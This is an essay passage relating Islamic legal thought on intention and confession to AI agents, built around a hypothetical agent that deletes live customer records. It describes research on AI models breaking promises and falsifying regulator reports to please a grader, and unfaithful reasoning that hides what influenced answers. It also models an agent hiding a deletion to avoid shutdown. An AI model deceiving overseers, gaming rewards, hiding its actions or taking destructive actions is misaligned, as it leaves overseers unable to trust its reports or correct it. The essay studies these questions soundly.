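Punishment, unlike compensation, usually requires guilt. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who causes an innocent or irresponsible person to commit a crime is responsible for that crime if he has the state of mind it requires. This resembles the view of the Muslim scholars who trace an AI's acts back to humans. This approach works well against an engineer who deliberately sends an agent to wipe a rival's records. But if the engineer honestly asked the agent to remove test data and it knowingly deleted live records, no human has the required state of mind, and the agent is the only candidate for punishment.

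One reason for punishing people is that they deserve it. To deserve punishment, someone seems to need to have understood that the act was wrong and been able to refrain, which is close to what the jurists mean by reason and free choice. They may also need to be able to suffer from the punishment. Courts fine companies, which can't suffer, but the fine reaches shareholders who can. A fine on an AI agent would reach nobody unless somebody else had supplied the money.

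Deterrence seems to require only that the agent take the penalty into account, not that it feel guilt or suffer. Suppose an agent values the disk space freed by deleting the records at 10 and counts being shut down as a loss of 20. If it expects a 60% chance of being caught, deleting them is worth 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2, so it leaves them alone. But the same penalty gives the agent a reason to hide what it does. If it could cut the chance of being caught to 10%, deleting would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, so it would delete the records and hide the deletion. An agent that didn't mind being shut down wouldn't have this reason to hide its actions.

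Developers also have options that a court never has with a human defendant. They can retrain the model, take away its access to live data or stop running it, and they don't need to decide whether it deserves any of this. Muawiya similarly had the madman restrained without punishing him. Clearer labels may be enough to restrain an agent that mistook the live records for test data, but an agent that read the label and deleted the records anyway would probably do so again.

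## Does an AI agent have anything that counts as an intention?

When a developer asks whether the agent knew that the records were live, the answer may be hidden, because nobody can observe what drove the agent. Or there may be no answer, because the agent never had a settled belief or aim. The two problems are easy to confuse, since the developer ends up not knowing either way.

### Hidden and absent intentions

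Jurists developed their methods for intentions that exist but are hidden from other people. The husband who pronounced divorce three times and God both know whether he was only repeating himself. The court disregards his intention, but nobody doubts that he had one. *Agents of Grace* (Mian 2022) quotes the theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) as calling niyya "a secret known only to God", which also implies that the intention exists.

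Muslim scholars also recognised that a person may lack an intention. In *Will, intention and Truthfulness*, an abridged English version of his book on the subject, al-Ghazali says that the early scholar Ibn Sirin did not pray over the body of Hasan al-Basri because the niyya (intention) for it had not yet arisen in him. Ibn Sirin's lack of intention was a definite fact, and he knew it. The case is harder when there is no fact about whether an agent has an intention. Jurists had little reason to prepare for this, because they believed that God knows what is in every heart.

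The jurists' methods don't establish whether an AI agent has intentions. Al-Jassas could still apply his weapon rule, because it didn't require him to find out whether the attacker aimed to kill, but his verdict wouldn't show whether the agent had an aim. The Shafi'i signs, such as repeated blows, are evidence of an intention only if there was one.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, may have produced such a case. They had language models play a version of twenty questions. A model received a list of ten numbers, or ten other items, and had to choose one secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which item it had chosen, so that asking didn't affect the main game. In the number game, GPT-4o's choice changed in about 43% of turns, and at least once in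 every game, yet its yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other. In the researchers' example, a model starts with an Arctic bear and switches to a panda after giving answers that are true of both.

Luo and colleagues describe this as a drifting internal goal. The model may instead never have chosen anything, and just named an item that fitted the conversation each time it was asked. When the researchers wrote the choice into the conversation, it stayed the same. They also trained a smaller model to give steadier answers, after which its choice changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, though the training may only have taught it to repeat itself. The models they tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

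The agent that deleted the customer records may likewise never have formed a belief about whether they were live. If so, asking it what it believed is like the researchers asking for the secret number.

### Al-Ghazali's analysis of intention

According to Mian, al-Ghazali held that a person needs knowledge, will and bodily power to act. Knowledge moves the will, and the will moves the limbs. Intention is the soul's movement towards whatever it sees as serving its purpose, and it comes between knowledge and action. Kashani, who reworked al-Ghazali's book for Shi'i readers, gives the example of eating. A man who doesn't recognise something as food can't set out to eat it. A sick man may know that food would be good for him but have no appetite, and a paralysed man may want it but be unable to reach for it.

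An intention also takes time to form. In *Abstracting Intention in Islamic Research*, Alias and Mokthar (2026) set out al-Ghazali's stages: a thought crosses the heart, an inclination follows, the heart judges that the act should go ahead, and the resolve becomes firm. Even then the person may regret the decision, forget it or meet an obstacle. They quote a saying of the Prophet that God forgives what people's hearts whisper to them, as long as they don't act on it or talk about it.

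Applying this analysis to an AI agent is a modern analogy, but several of its parts carry over. A belief or opinion, even a false one, meets al-Ghazali's standard for knowledge, because people are moved by how they perceive a thing rather than by the thing itself. On a functional account, an agent believes that a folder is live if it treats the folder as live when choosing what to do. Power carries over even more easily, since it corresponds to the agent's tools and permissions. An agent that tries to delete a locked folder is like the paralysed man, who has the will but not the power.

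Will is harder to establish, because an agent can represent a goal without fully acting on it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions to minimise emissions until a certain threshold was passed and then to maximise profit. In one version, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, ran the portfolio until the switch, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the green stocks they had inherited, although they were instructed to use the whole budget. They resemble the sick man who knows that he should eat. Similarly, evidence that an agent knew the folder was live doesn't show that it wanted the records gone.

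Al-Ghazali's stages are a reason not to read too much into a model's reasoning. An agent that considers wiping the live folder but decides against it has had something like a passing thought. An agent that makes a plan and continues with it after an error or interruption has come closer to firm resolve.

A functional account can cover only part of sincerity (*ikhlas*). One sense of the word, for al-Ghazali, is having a single motive, and he grants that even a man who acts only to show off has an unmixed intention. Researchers could test whether an agent has one motive or several. But sincerity in worship also means acting for God alone, and al-Ghazali thought that niyya depends partly on God's grace, so it comes more easily at some times than at others. No test of behaviour could detect this in a machine. Courts can't detect it in people either, but they can still decide cases about damaged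 property without it.

### Consciousness or goal-directed choice

Al-Ghazali held that intentions form in the heart, by which he meant a spiritual substance connected with the physical organ. *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (Abdelnour, 2025) relies on this tradition to argue that an AI cannot lead prayer. The leader needs niyya (intention), awareness of God and humble reverence, and only a conscious, believing human being can have these, so a machine that recites the words perfectly is only mimicking worship.

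This argument is convincing about prayer. Abdelnour also denies that AI has any intentions, on the grounds that it works by statistical pattern recognition. This is less convincing, because a description of how a system works doesn't settle whether it pursues goals. Al-Ghazali's example of an intention with a single motive is a man who sees a wild animal and runs away, and the man's intention doesn't depend on his faith.

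People who think that intention requires consciousness could reply that the man runs because he is afraid and it matters to him whether he is eaten. If nothing matters to a program, then perhaps its "aim" is just a convenient description of its behavior, as when people say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm.

On the other side, Chiappetta and Mahari define intentionality by behaviour and leave out consciousness. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give a practical reason for leaving it out. They argue that AI agents already make decisions that no human reviews, in pursuit of goals that differ from those of their makers and users. The law may therefore have to deter the agents themselves, and deterrence doesn't depend on consciousness.

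Much of this disagreement arises because people want the concept of intention for different purposes. Someone who asks whether an agent sinned needs to know whether it has a mind that can be accountable to God. An engineer who wants to know what the agent will do next week doesn't need to settle that, as long as the agent's aims are stable enough to make its behaviour predictable. The thermostat also passes this test, but only trivially, since it has one aim and one way of pursuing it.

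### Separating motives that usually agree

Kashani describes a man whose doctor tells him to stop eating just before the day of 'Arafah, when many Muslims fast. The man fasts, and either obeying the doctor or worshipping God would have been reason enough. An onlooker can't tell which reason he is acting on, but the man can work it out by asking himself whether he would still fast if one of them were missing.

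AI developers face a similar difficulty. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, implying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents implying the reverse.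 The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers did not put these preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and act accordingly. Each copy also needed a belief about both parties, because in earlier trials a model that learned only one party's preference tended to infer that the other parties agreed.

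They then gave the models a coding task in which each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
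| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on its prediction of what the grader would reward. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

These rates also let us estimate how often the model's beliefs about who wanted what caused an individual broken promise. If every run in which the late version breaks its promise under the second belief would also have ended in a broken promise under the first, then those beliefs caused about 78 of every 87 broken promises under the first belief, or 90%. For the early version, the figure is only 16 in 40, or 40%. Someone who blames a particular broken promise by the late version on those beliefs will therefore usually be right.

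Later versions may simply respond more to whatever they have read. To check this, Højmark and colleagues made 36 altered copies of each of four versions, using harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The influence of the grader's preference grew during training, while the results of conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. When they tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, though it did badly on three of four tests with the model trained to please users. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat on coding tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

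These results are good evidence that a model can have an aim that isn't apparent from its ordinary behaviour. But they come from a single training run of one model family, and mostly from short coding tasks. Training a model on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. And the method doesn't show whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

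### Aims that change with the context

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking for particular kinds of task, because a model may look for a grader in coding problems but not in ordinary conversation. The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether aims persist from one context to another.

Menon and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could keep to an assigned goal. For 30 steps, messages in a stock simulation pushed the models to give weight to emissions, although their instructions were to maximise profit. Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted much from the profit goal. When other models took over from it partway through, with its history in their context, several that had kept to the goal on their own continued its drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered fully in this test, and GPT-5.1 was the most consistent across all the settings. The wording of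 the instructions also mattered, since GPT-5-mini kept to the goal reliably only when told that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact results may be out of date.

In those experiments people supplied the goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models choose their own goals. People doing the same task explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most of the models either found one solution and stuck to it or performed poorly. Patterns differed between models, but runs of the same model varied little.

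An average over many runs may not show what happens within each one. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats an agent's persistence within a single interaction as separate from its consistency across differently worded prompts. Suppose an agent deletes the live folder in 50 runs out of 100. It may have settled early in every run on whether to delete the folder, or it may have wavered until the last moment every time. The average is the same, but each run contains something like a resolve only in the first case.

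### Whose intention?

Even a stable aim has to belong to a particular agent, and that agent can be hard to identify. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a group of small, cheap agents that examine the router. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, nobody can identify the one that approved the connection, and it isn't clear how many AI actors were involved.

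One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that all copies of the model share. The tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured belongs to the weights, and Molinaro and colleagues' finding that runs of the same model vary little also supports this candidate. But the weights contain no information about this customer folder. Only the running copy that opened the files could have known the files were live, so on al-Ghazali's analysis the intention to delete live records would have to belong to that copy.

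The running copy isn't entirely separate from its surroundings, though. In an experiment by Menon and colleagues, a model read GPT-4o-mini's history and continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. The model's aim seems to have come from that text rather than from its own weights.

The intention might also belong to a character the model is playing. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't intend to kill anyone, but a model that plays a ruthless system administrator with access to real files can actually delete them. A role can also become a lasting disposition. To make their test models, Højmark and colleagues told a model to act on behalf of one party, removed that instruction from the transcripts, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the party looked like the model's own goal, and trained the model on the result. The model then tended to favour that party without being told to.

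In a team of agents, one agent may have the knowledge and another the will. Suppose one agent opens the folder, finds that morning's orders and passes on only the folder's size. Another agent sees the size and deletes the folder without knowing about the orders. Al-Ghazali's account puts knowledge and will in one heart, so by that account neither agent intended to delete live records. If the whole team counts as one agent, it knew about the orders and deleted them.

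Arbel and colleagues want the law to create suitable units. They use "thin identity" for tying an AI's actions to a responsible human, and "thick identity" for picking out lasting AI actors with coherent goals. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate. The AIs in charge would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources. Companies that chose badly would run out of money, so the survivors would tend to act coherently.

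This might give courts something to penalise, but it is a prediction about how AIs would behave, and it assumes they have goals stable enough to protect. An AI that can acquire another agent's drift by reading its history would be a risky manager to appoint. The proposal also can't settle what an agent intended before anyone set up such a company.

### What would show that there is a fact to find

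Repeated trials could give good evidence that the agent had a definite aim. Suppose engineers restore it to the moment before the deletion and run it 100 times. It deletes the folder in 90 runs. They then free as much space elsewhere as the deletion would have freed and run it another 100 times, and it deletes the folder in only 5. If they predicted this, and the figures barely change when they reword the instruction or reorder the files, the agent was almost certainly deleting the folder to free space.

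But if a trivial rewording changes 90 and 5 to 40 and 45, the aim of freeing space does not explain the agent's behaviour under both wordings, and the engineers should look for another aim that does. If each explanation they try works for one wording and fails for the next, they should start to doubt that the agent has a general aim, although it might still have an aim in a narrower set of situations.

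They can also test the agent's beliefs by varying the evidence that the folder is live, although a clear label may make the agent more careful as well as better informed.

None of this would persuade someone who thinks that intention requires a soul. It would establish only a functional intention, and only as a tendency across many runs, whereas the company lost its records in a single run. If the agent deletes the folder in 90 runs out of 100, the original run was probably typical. If it deletes the folder in 50, chance may have determined what the agent did in the original run, because models usually pick their words partly at random.

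Luo and colleagues' game suggests that a commitment within a single run might exist in the text of the conversation, because their models held on to a choice when it was written down there. If the agent noted early on that the folder was live and that it would delete the folder anyway to free up space, and then worked towards that for twenty steps, the note could serve as al-Ghazali's firm resolve, but only if it guided the later steps.

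## Can an agent's own account of its reasons be believed?

The agent that deleted the live customer records might claim it made an honest mistake, or it might confess that it knew what it was deleting. Many people would believe the confession more readily, since people rarely invent things that get them into trouble. Fiqh accepts what people say against themselves for a similar reason, but it is unclear whether that reason applies to a model.

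### Admissions

In an admission (*iqrar*), someone concedes another person's claim against him. If a merchant says that he owes his neighbour 1,000 piastres, he has to pay, and the neighbour doesn't need witnesses. Under the Majalla (*admissions conditions governing admissions*), the merchant must be an adult of sound mind. A child can't admit a debt and his guardian can't admit one for him, though a child of good understanding who has permission to trade can make admissions about that trade. Bayynat's *Section 15*, a Shi'i ruling, is more lenient and accepts admissions from a discerning child who behaves reasonably in such matters.

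The merchant must also speak freely. Force or constraint voids an admission, presumably because a man in pain will say anything to make it stop. An admission also can't contradict obvious facts, so a boy who shows no signs of puberty can't admit that he is an adult.

The merchant can't take back an admission about a private right such as a debt. If he says that he lied, for example because he signed for a loan before the money arrived, the neighbour has to swear that the admission was true. A court judgment that the admission was false releases him. But for fixed punishments that concern only God's rights, a judge may accept a retraction, because doubt suspends the punishment.

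Under Article 78 of the *Ottoman Civil Code*, an admission affects only the person who makes it, while witness testimony can affect others. If the merchant says that he and his brother borrowed the money together, his admission counts only against himself.

The rule about deathbed admissions shows why this limit matters. Suppose a dying man has 1,000 piastres and two sons who would inherit 500 each. He says that he owes the elder son 600. If the debt is real, the elder son receives the 600 plus half of the remaining 400, or 800 in total, and the younger receives 200. Because the father is dying, the admission costs him nothing, but it costs the younger son 300. Under Article 73 it proves nothing unless the other heirs confirm it. If the father had said the same thing in good health, it would have been valid. So jurists seem to trust admissions largely because the speaker expects to lose by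 them.

### Words of divorce and words said in jest

Jurists sometimes accept a person's word about his own mind even when he has nothing to lose by giving it. In divorce law, they distinguish explicit words from allusive ones. Sedick, in *What Are The Explicit and Implicit Words of Divorce?*, gives the Shafi'i rule that a husband who says "I divorce you" has divorced his wife whether or not he intended to. Khan, in *Implied Divorce*, gives a similar Hanafi ruling on explicit words. But a husband who tells his wife to go back to her family might be ending the marriage or suggesting a visit. Under the Shafi'i rule, these words divorce her only if he intended them to.

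The husband may have a good reason to lie about this, for example if he has changed his mind overnight. His account still matters because the words fit both meanings and only he knows which he had in mind. The Hanafis also consider the circumstances, and give the same remark more weight if he makes it during an argument about divorce.

Explicit words can bind a speaker even when spoken in jest. IslamContent explains a report in which the Prophet names three things that are binding whether said seriously or as a joke: marriage, divorce, and taking back a wife after a divorce. Yet an admission made in jest has no weight, according to *Non-Acceptance of Evidence After Oath and Binding Effect of Confession*. The reason may be that "I divorce you" changes the marriage, while "I owe you 1,000" only reports a debt, which might not exist if the speaker was joking.

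By modern analogy, an AI agent produces both kinds of words. Its deletion command works like the explicit words of divorce, because the computer removes the folder even if the agent treated the whole task as a simulation. Its explanation is a report, which is useful only if it is true.

### Expression as a sign of hidden intent

In *Indexing the Self*, the anthropologist Brinkley Messick (2001) studies how jurists of the Zaydi school, a Shi'i school in Yemen, connect what people express with what they intend. The study covers acts that need two parties, such as contracts, and acts that one person can perform alone. The same issues arise in the Sunni schools. Messick's title treats expression as an index of the self, which means a sign with a real connection to the thing it indicates, as smoke has to fire.

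A person's words are evidence of their intention because intentions normally produce words that fit them, just as smoke is evidence of fire because fires produce smoke. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine looks much the same, but it isn't evidence of fire. Similarly, if an AI agent deletes records and then explains why, the explanation is evidence of its reasons only if whatever drove the deletion also shaped the explanation. A model can write a sensible explanation without that connection because it was trained on many explanations of mistakes.

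Jurists were also wary of some signs that looked clear. Messick (1989), in *Just Writing*, explains that early jurists did not accept contracts and other private documents as evidence in court. The Majalla, by contrast, treats a written admission like a spoken one, and an entry in a merchant's properly kept books counts as an admission if it records a debt he owes. These rules matter for AI agents because nearly all the evidence they leave is in writing.

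### Cost and self-knowledge

People have to pay for what they admit, but a model that writes "I knew the records were live" owes nobody money. Its developer may retrain it or stop using it, but it is far from clear that this prospect affects what the model writes. If its training rewarded humble and apologetic answers, a confession might even be the easiest answer for it to produce. The engineer or the hosting provider, however, may have to pay because of what the model wrote. In this respect, the model is more like the dying father, whose words cost somebody else 300 piastres, than like the merchant.

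People also presumably know their own minds, at least about simple matters. The husband knows whether he meant a divorce or a visit. Researchers can test whether a model has similar knowledge. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes the useful standard that what a model writes about itself is meaningful only if it predicts what the model does. Researchers can ask a model how it handles a certain kind of request and separately give it such requests, so that it can't see its description while acting or its actions while describing them. If a model writes that it always checks for live data before deleting a folder, it should usually check.

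### Hints planted in questions

In the best-known experiments on stated reasons, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Its main result, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), was that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

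Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, most of them from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a particular wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer. Models switched 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It found such an acknowledgment in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

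| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged improper influences more often than respectable ones. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. We would expect almost the reverse from a guilty person. Perhaps the models mention a stolen answer key because it is unusual, and leave out deferring to a professor because it is ordinary. If agents behave similarly, an agent is more likely to mention in its reasoning an administrator's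 password it shouldn't have used than a casual phrase in the instructions that led it to the wrong folder.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader standard. His own two methods also gave different results. Among answers changed by the professor hint, 97.3% acknowledged it according to a method that mostly searched for telltale phrases, compared with 53.9% according to the judge. This is probably because a model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it. For example, it can write that a professor favours answer B, say that it will work the problem out independently, and then arrive at B.

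*CRoS* (2026) reduces another source of error by using open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. It takes questions that the model answers correctly without help, then adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. With four options, a model may pick the hinted one by guessing, but without options it is much less likely to produce that particular wrong answer by chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is B might prompt a model to look for arguments for B, and one of those arguments might then lead it to choose B. If the model reports only that argument, it gives a real reason but leaves out what prompted the search. This seems right, and it suggests that people should worry less about an incomplete explanation than about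 one that cites a reason that made no difference. But the paper tested only three fairly small models, and an omission can still matter a lot. An agent might truthfully write that it deleted the largest folder to free the most space, but leave out that it had seen that morning's orders in the folder.

### Reasoning before the act and explanations afterwards

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Reasoning that an agent writes before deleting a folder can therefore affect the deletion, while an explanation it writes afterwards cannot. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares reasoning written before an answer with explanations written after it. For the explanations, the model gives a short answer and then justifies it in one to three sentences.

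Some evidence suggests that earlier reasoning does affect what agents do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents moved around simple grid worlds described in text. The researchers took the beginning of an agent's reasoning about one decision, inserted it into another, and made the agent act immediately. Its action followed the inserted reasoning. But changes in what the agents believed did not consistently explain changes in the actions they preferred. So even an accurate record of what an agent believed may not explain why it deleted a folder.

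An agent's account of its reasons can also be unreliable when it writes its reasoning before its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning as if they were still working it out.

Even so, the reasoning usually contains more than the final answer. Young found keywords connected with the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise. That may be too harsh, because the instructions told the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Article 67 of the Majalla attributes no statement to a man who keeps silent, unless he ought to have spoken. By that rule, a model that omits the hint from its answer has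 only kept silent, unless someone asked for its reasons, in which case its account is misleading.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), Lee tested the explanations that models gave for their choices after learning the correct answers. Lee gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which student wrote which. The task was tricky because the youngest had written the most formal answer. Lee then told each model who had written each answer and asked what had led it to its choices, which produced 603 explanations.

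DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical of the six models. Some form of the word "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, often about its own reasoning, and 108 began by thanking the user. But when the models saw the texts without any background, DeepSeek V4 was right only 23% of the time, the lowest score and below the 33% expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence was 88%.

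The older GPT-4o did almost as badly, with 25% right, but its explanations mentioned stereotypes only twice in 114. The two models seem to differ far more in how their explanations describe mistakes than in how many mistakes they make. Lee's study used only three texts on one topic and counted words rather than judging what each explanation meant, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

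Lee also compared the models' stated confidence with their results. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. Three of the others were more confident when they were wrong. A model's stated confidence that a folder held test data may therefore be poor evidence of whether it had good grounds for thinking so.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

To weigh the agent's explanation, consider again the made-up 1,000 wrongful deletions, 100 knowing and 900 mistaken. Suppose agents claim an honest mistake after 95% of the real mistakes and 80% of the knowing deletions. In the remaining cases, they write that they knew.

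| What the agent writes afterwards | Real mistakes | Knowing deletions | Chance that it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I mistook the records for test data" | 855 | 80 | 9% |
| "I knew the records were live" | 45 | 20 | 31% |

Before reading anything, the company should put the chance that the agent knew at 10%. A plea of honest mistake barely changes this. A confession triples it, but on these figures more than two-thirds of confessions are false. A confession would be much stronger evidence if agents almost never confessed to knowledge they didn't have, but DeepSeek V4's readiness to criticise itself is a reason not to assume that. The wording of the question also matters, because a model that tends to go along with users may agree with an angry manager who writes "You knew those were live, didn't you?"

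Reasoning from before the deletion deserves more weight. Suppose that in 60 of the 100 knowing cases the agent wrote beforehand that the folder was live, and that it did the same in 9 of the 900 mistakes, perhaps because it later mixed up two folders. Given such a note, the chance that the agent knew is 60 in 69, or 87%. The note could also have influenced the deletion. And the agent wrote it before anyone had complained, much as a merchant usually makes an entry in his books before there is any dispute. The absence of such a note is weaker evidence of innocence, because models often leave out things that influenced them.

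The agent's later explanation can still give engineers ideas to test. If the agent writes that a file called "sample_orders" misled it, engineers can check whether the file exists, remove it and run the task again. If the agent then leaves the folder alone, the explanation has led to a correct prediction, which is the standard *Self-CTRL* proposes. If the agent deletes the folder as often as before, the file probably wasn't the reason.

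### Why a model's confession is not an admission

Applying the Majalla's conditions to an AI agent's confession is a modern analogy, and the confession fails the most basic of them. An admission binds only the person who makes it, and the agent has no property and, on the majority view, no capacity to owe anything. The closest parallel is a child with permission to trade, since a company likewise authorises an agent to perform certain tasks. But the child can have his own money to pay with, and permission to trade doesn't let him admit somebody else's debts.

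The company might still want to use the agent's words against the hosting provider. They can't bind the provider as an admission, because the provider didn't make them. They also fail as testimony, which can affect other people, because the Majalla requires witnesses to be impartial and upright and does not let them give evidence about their own acts. It also rejects a salaried employee's evidence in favour of his employer, which suggests similar caution when a provider's own agent writes that the provider had set everything up correctly.

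The provider can make its own admission. If its managers read the agent's log and concede that they gave the agent access to live records without permission, that concession counts against the provider as an ordinary admission, whatever the agent wrote.

The agent's confession could then serve as supporting evidence. *Admissibility of Iqrar as Evidence* describes a comparable rule for human defendants in Sharia courts, where an explicit confession can be enough to convict but an implied admission needs corroboration. A model's confession should probably need corroboration however explicit it is, since a model can easily produce clear wording. In the case of the deleted records, the log of which files the agent had opened might corroborate the confession.

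## Can looking inside a model settle what it intended?

Engineers who doubt the agent's confession could check it against the model's internals. But al-Nawawi's rule leaves what is hidden to God, and whether a new instrument changes that rule depends on why jurists adopted it. A reliable reading would remove the reason for the rule if they adopted it only because nobody could read hearts, but not if judges have no authority to search hearts at all.

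### Impossible or unauthorised

The Prophet's question to Usama, whether he had split open the dead man's heart, fits either explanation. Another report points more clearly to a lack of authority. While the Prophet was sharing out gold, a man accused him of not fearing God, and Khalid ibn al-Walid, one of the Prophet's companions, wanted to kill the man. The Prophet refused because the man might be someone who prays. Khalid objected that many people who pray say things that are not in their hearts, and the Prophet answered that he had not been commanded to open people's hearts. Both al-Bukhari and Muslim include this report in their collections, and Aydın cites it among the texts that recommend judging by what is outward.

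A saying in Hadith Unlocked's *Making Judgment of people keeping in view their evident actions* suggests that the authority to judge intentions belongs to God. It says that people who profess Islam, pray and give alms keep their lives and property safe, and that God will take care of their reckoning.

Al-Shafi'i took the argument further with the case of the hypocrites of Medina, who professed Islam without believing in it. Aydın reports that he held the Prophet had to treat them according to their outward conduct. In the *Umm*, his main legal work, al-Shafi'i adds that God had told the Prophet about people who showed one thing and hid another, but had not allowed him to judge them by what they hid. They went on marrying Muslims and inheriting from them. If the Prophet knew and still accepted their profession of faith, ignorance of what people believe can't be the only reason to judge them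 by their outward conduct.

His restraint has another possible explanation. When 'Umar, later the second caliph, wanted to kill the best-known hypocrite, the Prophet told him to leave the man alone, so that people would not say that Muhammad kills his companions. That reason sounds more like a political judgment than a limit on what a judge may consider. Malik, for one, did not think that an outward profession of faith always protects a secret unbeliever whom the authorities have exposed.

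In another of al-Shafi'i's cases, though, the evidence came from ordinary observation. A husband accused his wife of adultery without witnesses, and both swore solemn oaths, which ended the marriage and spared them punishment. The Prophet remarked that if the child looked a certain way, the husband had told the truth. The child did look that way, but the Prophet still did not punish the wife, because God's rule had already settled the matter. This case concerns an act rather than an intention, but it shows that a court can have good evidence of the truth and still not be allowed to use it.

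### Circumstantial evidence and the judge's own knowledge

Ibn al-Qayyim, the Hanbali who attacked legal devices, also criticised judges who refused to look beyond witnesses and confessions. In his book on judicial method, he defined evidence as whatever makes the truth clear. He gave the example of a bareheaded man chasing someone who is wearing one turban and carrying another. Nobody saw a theft, but a judge who let the second man keep the spare turban merely because he was holding it would be ignoring obvious evidence that he stole it.

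Ibn al-Qayyim still relied on evidence that people could see. A reading of a model's internals is arguably evidence of this kind, because other experts with access to the model can repeat the measurement. On this modern analogy, the reading is closer to visible evidence, such as the spare turban, than to direct knowledge of what is in the heart.

But often only the developer has that access. Jurists discussed a similar problem when they asked whether a judge may rule on his private knowledge. Suppose a judge sees a man borrow money, and the man later denies the debt in that judge's court. Abu Hanifa let the judge rule on what he knew in private claims like this one if he had learned it while in office, but generally not in cases of fixed punishments. The Shafi'is usually took a similar view. The Malikis and most Hanbalis did not allow it, so the judge would have to testify before another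 judge. Later Hanafis also withdrew the permission, because they no longer trusted judges with it.

The judge in this example is right about the debt. His critics worried that nobody else could tell an honest judge from one who had invented the loan. In a report that al-Bukhari includes, 'Umar and another companion agree that if a ruler sees a man committing adultery or theft, his testimony counts as that of only one Muslim.

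### Doubt and the standard of proof

Fiqh requires the strongest proof for the *hudud*, the fixed punishments for crimes such as theft and fornication. Under a legal maxim, judges should avoid imposing these punishments when there is doubt. Wright quotes al-Kasani applying the same idea to retaliation for killing, which requires an intention free of any doubt.

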